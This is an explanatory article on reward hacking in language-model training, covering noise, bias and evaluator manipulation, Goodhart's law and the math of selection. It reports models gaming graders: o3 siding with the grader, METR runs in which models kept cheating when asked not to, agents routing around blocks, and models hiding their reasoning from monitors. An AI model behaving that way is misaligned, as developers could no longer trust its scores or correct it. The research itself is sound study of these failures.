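# Do fixes for noisy reward signals also fix biased rewards and manipulated evaluators?

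## Three ways a reward can be wrong, and what a fix can do to each

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. Developers then adjust the model to make its answers useful. Much of this adjustment is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, an evaluator scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. The evaluator may be a human rater, another model or an ordinary program. Its score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, which is the quality developers want but usually cannot measure on millions of answers.

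Reward hacking occurs when training pushes a policy toward answers that score well without being good. Researchers often explain it by Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Many standard remedies treat the proxy reward as a noisy measurement of the true reward. They average several proxies, discount uncertain scores, clean the labels, or correct for the error rate. But a reward can also be wrong because it measures the wrong thing, or because the policy has learned to manipulate the evaluator. Remedies for noise may do nothing about either problem.

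### From judgments to a training signal

Summarization is the running example. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. Hired labelers read a post and two summaries of it, then picked the better summary.

The canonical way to turn such picks into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden number $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

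$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the formula, a rater is equally likely to prefer either of two responses with equal rewards. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that the rater perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, which yields the formula. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise treats preferences as a noisy reflection of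 underlying strengths. The standard recipe therefore models only chance error and doesn't account for a rater who favors long answers or believes something untrue.

A reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the score. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average of $-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ is the one she rejected. This loss depends only on differences between scores, so the data don't determine the zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written reference summaries had an average score of 0.

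There are two common ways to use the finished reward model. Best-of-K leaves the policy as it is: draw K responses and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the policy $\pi$ itself, so as to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term, the KL penalty, charges the policy for moving its output distribution away from the starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, at a price of $\beta$ per unit of distance. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for including it. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those on which the reward model trained. The best policy for this objective has a closed form, which Zeng and colleagues also give:

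$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

An error of size $b$ in the proxy therefore multiplies a response's odds, relative to a response without the error, by $e^{b/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$ and an error of 0.5, that is a factor of about 150. The factor is the same whether the error comes from carelessness, taste or deception.

Answers in mathematics and programming can be rewarded without modelling human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker such as an answer key or a test suite returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a lucky guess with invented working gets the same reward as a sound derivation. Checkers also misjudge the answer itself, sometimes at random and sometimes systematically.

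### One summary, three errors

Suppose a rater compares two summaries of a Reddit post, A and B, and A is better. She can still prefer B, for quite different reasons.

A rater may click the wrong button through inattention. Suppose 80% of attentive raters would choose A, and one click in ten is a mistake. The recorded share for A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. A single rater gets the pair wrong about a quarter of the time, but the majority of a hundred raters almost never does. With more votes the share still settles at 74%, so steady carelessness makes the preference for A look somewhat weaker than it is, but the order comes out right. This is noise error, which comes from chance and averages out with more independent data or judgments.

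The rater may also prefer longer summaries. Suppose B's extra sentences add 0.5 to the reward every rater perceives. The choice probabilities then reflect the true reward plus a length bonus, and a reward model with enough data converges on that sum. Raters choose the longer of two equally good summaries 62% of the time, and ten thousand more comparisons would only estimate that percentage more precisely. This error is systematic because it depends on a property of the prompt or the response, and adding more data of the same kind doesn't remove it. It is also exploitable because it raises the policy's reward for longer responses, and any policy can learn to write more. The arithmetic is the same if the bias comes from the designers' instructions rather than from the raters who apply them.

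To limit the effect of length, Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose reference summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long. Their models still learned to write longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the models' summaries to the references by about 5 percentage points, leaving the largest model at about 65%. How much of those 5 points is error depends on the true reward, because a longer summary also covers more of the post. In the same project, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These figures measure noise only imperfectly, because some disagreement comes from stable differences in taste, and a preference that everyone shares produces no disagreement.

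Finally, B may contain a confident false claim that the rater cannot check, for instance about a document she can't open. She thinks B is the more informative summary, and so would a hundred other raters in her position. This is evaluator manipulation, which is behavior that earns reward by changing what the evaluator believes, sees or records, without doing the task any better. One way to distinguish it from a bias is to give the rater the facts. If she learns what the document contains, she no longer prefers B, whereas a rater who likes length can know both word counts and still prefer the longer summary.

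| | Does it vanish with more independent judgments? | Does it go with a feature of the response? | Does it exist only because the policy acts on the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip of attention | Yes | No | No |
| Liking for length | No | Yes | No |
| False claim the rater cannot check | No | Yes | Yes |

Manipulation is also a systematic error in the statistical sense, but the table's last column shows why it needs its own name. An evaluator's preference for length exists whatever the policy does, so researchers can measure it on a fixed set of summaries and try to subtract it. A manipulative response creates the evaluator's false belief, and next month's policy may create a different one. Surveys do not always separate bias from manipulation this way. Wang and colleagues put exploiting a judge's blind spots and manipulating the judge at one level, and tampering with tests, logs and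 cameras at another. In the table, a stationary blind spot is a bias, while swaying a judge and rewriting a test are both manipulation.

### Cases near the borders

Extrapolation is the hardest case to classify. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model, treated its score as the truth, and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. The gold model always chose the response it scored higher, so the labels contained no accidental errors. Even so, when a policy was optimized against a proxy, its gold score rose and then fell as it moved away from its starting point, while its proxy score kept rising.

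The error behind that fall is probably part noise and part bias. Larger sets of comparisons gave better gold scores and less overoptimization, as we would expect if the error were noise. But comparisons of the same kind all come from the region where the policy started. If longer answers were always better in that region, a reward model can learn that longer is better without limit, and more data from the region will not correct it. A workable test is to train several reward models on independently drawn data and compare their scores for a response far from all of it, treating error that varies between models as noise and error they share as systematic. Fresh labels for such distant responses, which are a different kind of data, might fix both.

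An error can also be noise for whoever builds the reward model but a fixed bias for the policy trained against it. Suppose the long summaries in a small dataset happened to be the better ones, so the reward model learned to score length highly. The builder can treat this as noise because it would disappear on a new sample. But the policy trains against the one finished model, which gives the same summary the same score every time, so the error is as fixed as any human taste. "Independent data" therefore has to mean fresh judgments and fresh training samples, not repeated queries to a frozen reward model.

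A policy can also hit on a bias in the reward by accident and then pursue it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents how the company's models, from GPT-5.1 onward, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. The main cause was a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, this reward tended to score answers with the creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, and training later models on outputs that contained it reinforced it.

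The reward already favored goblins, so the goblins are an exploitable systematic error. Some sampled answers contained a goblin by chance, but randomness in what the policy tries does not make the reward noisy. The goblins are not manipulation, since no evaluator came to believe anything false.

### What "deliberate" can mean

We don't need to assume intent to explain the goblins, or to explain cases that look like fraud. Gao and colleagues recall a simulated robotic hand that was trained with human feedback and learned only to appear to grasp a ball. This is evaluator manipulation by the definition above, because the human judges saw a successful grasp that had not happened, but the system was far too simple to reason about its judges. Reinforcement learning makes behavior that scored well more likely, so if hovering in front of the ball scores well, the hand will do it more often.

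The usual definitions don't require intent on the system's part. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 firsthand accounts of surprising solutions, illustrates the mechanism with a cleaning robot that may hide things in the wrong cabinets if it is rewarded for minimizing visible clutter.

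*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025) contrasts older systems, which came across exploits during random exploration, with newer ones that often reason about how their work will be evaluated. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gathers later evidence. In one benchmark, 72% of reward-hacking episodes came with an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. In a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR, a model hacked the task in 80% of runs. The rate was still 80% with an added request not to cheat, and it was 95% with a request to use methods that the task's designer likely intended.

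"Deliberate" can mean here that the behavior depends on what the model represents about its evaluator, which is testable. Written reasoning that mentions the grader is some evidence of this, though models can leave such reasoning out. A better test is to change the model's information about the grader and see whether its behavior changes. Rogero reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research did this with the model o3. They fine-tuned it on various assumptions about what users and developers want and what the grading algorithm rewards, then put the two in conflict. The model strongly favored what the grader rewards, and more so in later stages of training.

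How far this goes is disputed. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of the term. Misspecified-reward exploitation is a relation between a trained model, the reward it trained on and the reward its developers wanted. Task gaming is cheating on a task set out in the prompt, and it can arise even after training with perfect labels. The two nearly coincide in a "reward seeker", a model that pursues reward for its own sake, but the post's author knew of no such model in March 2026. The o3 result, published in July, weakens that position, although siding with the grader in a conflict still falls short of pursuing reward for its own sake.

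We can sort errors without settling whether the model intended them. The questions in the table are about how a response gets its score, and a false claim is scored the same way whether it came from a plan or a lucky sample. Intent matters more for predicting what happens after a fix. Rogero notes that when developers at the Qwen Team blocked certain GitHub actions that let coding agents cheat, the agents tried other commands to get around the block.

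### The match with Goodhart's law

Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), an older classification, covers many of the same failures. It lists four ways in which a proxy fails under optimization. In the regressional variant, selecting for the proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is shorter. In the extremal variant, very high proxy values occur in conditions very different from the usual ones. For example, the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk. In the causal variant, someone intervenes on a proxy that does not cause the goal, like a person who takes up basketball in order to grow. In the adversarial variant, another agent games the measure, as when aspiring players lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) added simple models and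 subtypes in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and noted that the variants often occur together.

Noise error looks like the regressional variant, and mostly it is. Let the proxy be $\hat X = X + Z$, with true reward $X$ and an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the true reward to expect at a given proxy score is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

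With equal variances, half of any apparent gain is real. The expected true reward never falls as the proxy rises, so the fall in their experiments must have come from some other variant or from errors with a different distribution. However, the formula only requires $Z$ to be independent of quality, not to average out over raters. If raters share a fondness for semicolons that has nothing to do with quality, the resulting error is regressional by the formula, but it is also systematic because collecting more judgments would not remove it. A regressional effect can therefore come from a shared bias as well as from noise.

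Systematic error appears in several variants, and Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two of them. The error is extremal if longer answers were better within the range of the training data but stop being better beyond it. It is causal if informative answers tend to be both long and good, so that padding makes an answer longer without making it more informative.

Evaluator manipulation is the hardest of the three to place in the Goodhart taxonomy. Manheim and Garrabrant classify a teacher who alters grades as a causal case if the teacher relies on the grades, and as an adversarial case if somebody else does. Krakovna and Kumar, in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2019), count tampering with the reward as causal and find no fixed place for the adversarial variant, since an adversary can use any gap between proxy and goal. Demski and Garrabrant,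 in *Embedded Agency* (2019), consider whether the manipulation of humans is extremal, causal or perhaps a fifth type. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* tentatively raises part of the difficulty, which is that the adversarial variant is defined in terms of agents and the others are defined statistically. Asking whether the policy acts on the evaluator avoids having to decide what counts as an agent, but it puts the robotic hand in the same category as a model that reasons about its grader.

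According to Demski and Garrabrant, the variants of Goodhart's law tend to appear in order as optimization increases, with regressional first and adversarial last. They warn that solving some of the variants does not mean one has beaten Goodhart's law.

### Four verdicts on a fix

Gao and colleagues worked out a case in which one fix affects two kinds of error differently. The fix is to retrain the reward model several times on fresh labels as the policy changes. Under simplifying assumptions, this raises the final gold score by an amount proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds. The whole gain comes from the term that they associate mainly with extremal error, while the term that they associate with regressional error does not change.

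Most of the remedies considered here were designed for noise. Each can be judged by how it changes the true reward lost to systematic error or manipulation. A remedy carries over if it reduces that loss, has no effect if the loss stays the same, and worsens the error if the loss grows. It masks the error if the measured signs improve while the error itself remains or grows, so it can mask and worsen an error at once. Adding a monitor of the model's written reasoning to the training signal can mask hacking, because models may obscure their reasoning and continue to hack, as Rogero reports. The comparison has to hold the amount of optimization fixed, because otherwise a remedy that only slows training will seem to reduce the loss.

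The same fix can reduce one kind of error, leave another unchanged, and make a third worse. Suppose ten raters score summary B, which makes a false claim about the document. Only one of them can open the document, and that rater marks B down. A filter that drops any rating far from the average would remove many slips. It would not reduce the preference for length, because all ten raters share it. It would make the manipulation more effective by discarding the low rating from the one rater who caught the false claim. B's score would go up, and the remaining ratings would agree more closely than before.

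## Why removing noise can strengthen selection for a bias

The filter in that example did harm by discarding the one informed rating, but removing noise from a reward can strengthen a bias even if it discards nothing of value. Picking the highest-scoring response selects for anything that raises scores, including quality, bias and luck. When luck affects the scores less, quality and bias both have more influence on the choice. Whether the result is better depends on how much harm the bias does, and a short calculation shows how much would make it worse.

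### A score made of quality, bias and noise

Let the proxy reward of a response be

$$R=q+b+n.$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the response, $b$ is the credit it gets for some irrelevant feature such as length, and $n$ is chance error. All three are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and their variances are $V_q$, $V_b$ and $V_n$. The true reward is

$$u=q-c\,b,$$

where $c$ is the harm the feature does per unit of credit. At $c=0$ the feature is harmless. At $c=2$ it costs the user twice what it earns from the evaluator.

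Best-of-K keeps the response with the highest $R$. Since $R$ is normal with variance $S^2=V_q+V_b+V_n$, the winner's expected score is $m_K S$, where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. The next step is to find how much true reward comes with a given score. For jointly normal variables the answer is a straight line:

$$\mathbb{E}[u\mid R]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}\,R=\frac{V_q-cV_b}{S^2}\,R.$$

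Putting the winner's expected score in place of $R$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[u]=m_K\,\frac{V_q-cV_b}{\sqrt{V_q+V_b+V_n}}.$$

The same steps give the winner's expected bias, $m_K V_b/S$.

Take $V_q=V_b=1$ and $K=100$, for which $m_K$ is about 2.51. Suppose a fix cuts the noise variance from 4 to 1, as averaging four independent ratings would.

| Expected value for the winner of 100 | $V_n=4$ | $V_n=1$ |
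|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 6.14 | 4.34 |
| Quality $q$ | 1.02 | 1.45 |
| Bias $b$ | 1.02 | 1.45 |
| Noise $n$ | 4.09 | 1.45 |
| True reward if $c=0$ | 1.02 | 1.45 |
| True reward if $c=2$ | −1.02 | −1.45 |
| Proxy minus true reward if $c=2$ | 7.17 | 5.79 |

The fix raises the true reward by 41% if the bias is harmless, but makes the loss 41% larger if $c=2$. Meanwhile, the gap between proxy and true reward shrinks from about 7.2 to 5.8, so a developer who tracked only that gap would think the fix had worked.

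The noise variance appears only in the formula's denominator, so in this model reducing noise changes the size of the true reward but not its sign. The sign depends on whether $V_q$ exceeds $cV_b$, and only changing the bias or its harm can alter that. With the noise variance left at 4 and $c=2$, cutting $V_b$ from 1 to 0.25 moves the true reward from −1.02 to +0.55.

This is an illustration, with variances chosen for easy arithmetic. The case $c=2$ is also extreme, because the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of −0.18 before any selection. A developer who obtained trustworthy judgments of a few hundred ordinary responses would probably notice the negative correlation. A proxy that looks good on ordinary responses but still does harm under selection is more worrying, and the normal model cannot produce one.

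### The optimizer's curse

The winner's inflated score has an older name in decision analysis, the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the term to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each with an independent error of standard deviation 1. Every estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed. The expected disappointment falls as the options' true values lie further apart. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of the 2006 paper's simulated figures but kept this finding.

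The same effect appears when a language-model system proposes changes to itself and keeps the one with the best measured result. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) splits the overstatement of the winner's gain into two terms. One is regression to the mean, which grows with the number of candidates and shrinks as measurement becomes more reliable. The other is the expected value of an error common to all the candidates, which is zero if the selection data are fresh. An acceptance rule can add to the bias. If a change does harm of size $e$ and the measurement error has standard deviation $e$, the error averages zero over all trials but about $1.53e$ over the trials in which the system accepts the change because it appears to help.

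The standard cure is Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls every estimate toward what the analyst expected beforehand, and pulls harder when the estimate is noisy. In the model above, the analyst can learn $V_n$ by having the same responses rated several times. The right correction for noise is then to multiply every score by

$$\frac{V_q+V_b}{V_q+V_b+V_n},$$

which is one third when $V_n=4$. The forecast for the winner drops from 6.14 to 2.05, and 2.05 is exactly what $q+b$ averages for the winner. The noise part of the curse is gone. But the true reward is still 1.02 if the bias is harmless and −1.02 if $c=2$. Repeated ratings cannot divide the remaining variance between quality and bias, since both are the same in every rating.

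This shrinkage doesn't change the choice either, because multiplying all the scores by one third preserves their order. Shrinkage affects the choice only when some candidates' scores are noisier than others. An analyst who knew $V_b$ and $c$ could do better. At $c=2$ the right multiplier is −1/6, so she would pick the lowest-scoring response. But she needs measurements of the true reward to learn $V_b$ and $c$.

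### Fixed K and independent errors

The calculation held K at 100 before and after the fix, but developers may not. At the old noise level, K would have to rise to about 3,000 to change the true reward as much as the fix did. In this model, reducing noise is therefore equivalent to drawing more samples. A developer could instead draw fewer samples after the fix, since 16 scored with the cleaner proxy yield the same quality and bias as 100 scored with the noisy one.

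Current advice favors more search. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained small proxy reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest true reward they could reach by optimizing a proxy grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This trend held when random noise flipped 33.6% of the labels. They conclude that the distance a policy may move from its starting point should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

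That advice is sensible when the labels are right on average, as they were in this experiment, where even the noisy labels followed the true reward. If the labels share a harmful bias, a developer who follows the advice strengthens selection for that bias in two ways, through the cleaner proxy and through the larger budget.

Assuming that noise is independent of quality is a stronger assumption than fixing K. Scores may be noisier for bad responses than for good ones, perhaps because raters find muddled answers hard to judge. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-K then converges on the quality level where the noise is largest, even if the noise is normal and averages zero at every level. An extremely high score is more likely to come from a bad response with a huge lucky error than from a good response with a modest one. The outcome can be worse than picking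 at random. In one simulation that failed this way, the proxy still had a ranking accuracy of 0.83. Reducing that noise could turn a harmful selection into a helpful one, which is an exception to the rule that noise reduction keeps the sign of selection's effect.

The bias can also depend on quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, model the goal and the discrepancy (the proxy minus the goal) as correlated normal variables. For the model above, their formula for the expected goal has the same slope as the line for $\mathbb{E}[u\mid R]$. They show that the goal keeps rising with the proxy whenever the goal's variance exceeds the discrepancy's. They call this result benign, although the correlation between proxy and goal fades among the top candidates. Their condition is sufficient for a positive slope, but the case $c=2$ doesn't meet it, because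 the true reward has a variance of 5 and the discrepancy has a variance of 10 even after the fix.

### When the true reward rises and then falls

With normal distributions, more selection either always helps or always hurts. Experiments often find a rise followed by a fall, as Gao and colleagues did in 2022 with their gold reward model. That model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers measured optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point. For best-of-K that divergence is $\log K-(K-1)/K$, so a K of 100 corresponds to a $d$ of about 1.9. They fitted the gold score with

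$$d\,(\alpha-\gamma d)\ \text{ for best-of-K},\qquad d\,(\alpha-\gamma\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ for each method.

The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\gamma$ and the second at $d=e^{\alpha/\gamma-1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-K formula using data up to $K=1{,}000$, then confirmed its prediction up to $K=60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\gamma$, so their curves peaked later and higher. A policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-K did for the same gain, so $d$ is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

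The normal model accounts for only the $\alpha$ term in the best-of-K formula. Its true reward is close to a straight line in $d$ because $m_K$ grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\log K}$, so the model has no counterpart to $\gamma$, the term that produces the fall.

The experiments behind these curves left out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, including cases where labelers choose answers that only appear good. Gao and colleagues also did not expect to capture adversarial behavior, because their models were too weak for it, and they warned that the scaling laws might break down once models were capable of it. Frontier models now game their graders, so the 2022 curves are a poor guide to how those models will behave under heavy optimization.

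The true reward can fall even without noise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a toy problem with a handful of possible outputs, where every probability can be computed exactly. Under one proxy, best-of-K raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it toward 0.10 as K approaches 4,096. Under another proxy, the true reward falls from the start, as it does at $c=2$.

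Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern in small simulated worlds such as grids and mazes of random transitions. They built each proxy by mixing the true reward with another, random reward, and computed the policies directly from the known rules of each world, without sampling. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of experiments. They explain the fall geometrically, treating the achievable behaviors as a solid with flat faces and a reward as a direction in which to push. If the proxy's direction differs only a little from the true reward's, both usually lead to the same corner of the solid, but beyond a critical angle the proxy leads to a different one. A misspecified reward alone can therefore cause the fall, though it did not in most of the experiments.

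### Heavy tails

Whether selection stops helping depends largely on how likely extreme errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as the goal plus an independent discrepancy and study the candidates with the highest measures. If both are normal, the correlation between measure and goal among those candidates fades very slowly. If the goal is bounded and the discrepancy is exponential, the expected goal levels off and further selection is useless, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. In their strong version, the discrepancy follows a power law, under which huge values are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution, and the expected goal rises and then falls back toward the average of unselected candidates.

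When errors are normally distributed, a response with an extreme score is most likely a good response with a fairly large error, because a single enormous error is so improbable. If errors instead follow a power law, the extreme score most likely comes from one enormous error. Such an error can happen to a response of any quality, so the score carries almost no information about quality.

Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for thick-tailed discrepancies between a measure and the goal, a correlation of 0.9 is enough to safely pick about the top half of candidates, but no smaller group. Safely picking the top 1%, which is roughly what best-of-100 does, requires a correlation of 0.99995.

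In the model with $R=q+b+n$, the effect of hard selection depends on which term has the heavy tail. If it is the chance error $n$, hard selection ends up picking responses with large chance errors, whose quality and bias are both average. The noise then keeps the search from finding better responses, but it also protects against the bias, and reducing the noise removes that protection. If the bias $b$ has the heavy tail and does any harm, the winner's bias keeps growing with K and the true reward falls without limit. Reducing the noise does not prevent this fall and lets it begin at a smaller K.

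Selection can also fail when the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which selection drives the expected goal to minus infinity. The discrepancy's tail is thickest where the goal is worst, so the most extreme scores come from the worst candidates.

A lighter tail also does not always help when the errors depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large discrepancies tend to occur with small values of the goal. Selection pushes the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail. Both results are existence proofs, and neither paper estimates how common such dependence is in trained reward models.

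El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose users gradually come to want what it has shown them. The designers' measure underestimated how strongly this happens. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the algorithm that scored best on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, while the best available scored 56,539. More precise evaluation against the same mistaken measure would have picked the same algorithm.

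### A rare exploit beneath the noise

A bias concentrated in a few unusual responses can have a similar effect without any infinite tail. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives what he calls Goodhart amplification for a reward with a spurious component $s$:

$$r=wq+(1-w)s.$$

Training with a KL penalty of price $\beta$ multiplies the share of responses of quality $q$ by a factor proportional to

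$$e^{wq/\beta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{(1-w)s/\beta}\mid q\big].$$

The first part favors good responses. The second part favors whatever quality level tends to come with a high spurious score, and it can outweigh the first as $\beta$ falls.

Gans gives an example with three possible answers and $w=0.6$. The policy initially gives each of the first two answers 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time.

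| Answer | Starting share | Quality | Spurious score | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The average quality at the start is 0.743. The proxy is positively correlated with quality because it ranks the two common answers in the right order. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy gives only the third answer, and average quality falls to 0.4.

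We can use the same three answers to test the rule that noise reduction keeps the sign. With exact scores, best-of-4 raises average quality to 0.84, since the third answer seldom turns up among four samples. It usually turns up among 100, so best-of-100 picks it 87% of the time, which lowers average quality to 0.47. If we add an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every score, best-of-100 picks the third answer only about 6% of the time, and average quality is about 0.87. The third answer leads the first by only 0.02, so the error usually outweighs its advantage, while the second answer trails by enough to lose nearly every time.

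Removing the noise takes this system from 0.87, well above its starting point, to 0.47, well below it. So outside the normal model, removing only the noise can make a helpful selection harmful, even though the proxy tracks quality on ordinary answers. The numbers are invented, but a real system could plausibly have both a rare bad response that slightly outscores the good ones and enough search to find it.

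How often real reward models have such a defect is an empirical question. As Gui and colleagues emphasize, best-of-K uses only the order of the scores, so its results depend on how good the responses are at each rank. They show that true reward can fall as K grows only if average quality declines somewhere along the ranking. They also show that a defect confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of responses has little effect until K is near $1/\delta$, which is 50 for Gans's third answer.

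They then examined 13 learned reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than the average response. With Starling-7B, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered the share of correct ones by 16.5 percentage points compared with picking at random. With Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked when picking from 2 programs and was 5.9 points lower when picking from 32.

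Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted these failures about as well as the specialized statistic for the top ranks did. In most of the combinations, selection behaved much as the normal model predicts for a mild bias, so removing noise from the scores should help in those cases. But we can learn little from a pool of 32 responses about an exploit that appears once in a thousand responses, and reinforcement learning can make such a rare response common.

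## Training experiments that inject one kind of error at a time

To study how training changes how often a policy produces an exploit, researchers break a correct checker in a known way, train the policy against the broken version, and use the original to measure the true score. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a correct checker takes little compute to run. The experiments suggest that the kind of error a checker makes affects the result of training more than the frequency of the error does.

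### Random flips and the index J

A checker can err in two directions. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers it rejects. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two in a quantity known as Youden's index:

$$J=1-\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR}.$$

A perfect checker has $J=1$ and a coin flip has $J=0$. If a checker accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, $J$ is negative.

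Suppose the errors are random, so that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance and every correct answer has the same chance of rejection. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average recorded reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid r^*]=\mathrm{FPR}+J\,r^*.$$

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that draws a group of answers to each problem and compares them. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Subtracting the average removes the constant FPR and leaves the true difference between answers multiplied by $J$. With an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%, correct answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so the gap is 0.7 instead of 1. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the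 gap but can't change its sign.

From this, Rad and colleagues derive how the share $p$ of wrong answers changes during training:

$$\dot p=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of change. Wrong answers disappear if $J$ is positive and eventually replace correct ones if it is negative. If $J$ is zero, the policy only drifts. As long as $J$ stays positive, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not what it converges to.

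The experiments used Python problems and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which solved about 13% of the validation problems before training. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps.

| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

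The change of direction at $J = 0$ is clear. The claim that noise doesn't change where training ends up has less support, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. Even in theory, noise leaves the endpoint unchanged only without a KL penalty. Rad and colleagues show that with one, the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty's pull toward the starting policy. A smaller $J$ moves that balance closer to the starting policy, so noise lowers accuracy however long training lasts.

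### How much random noise models tolerate

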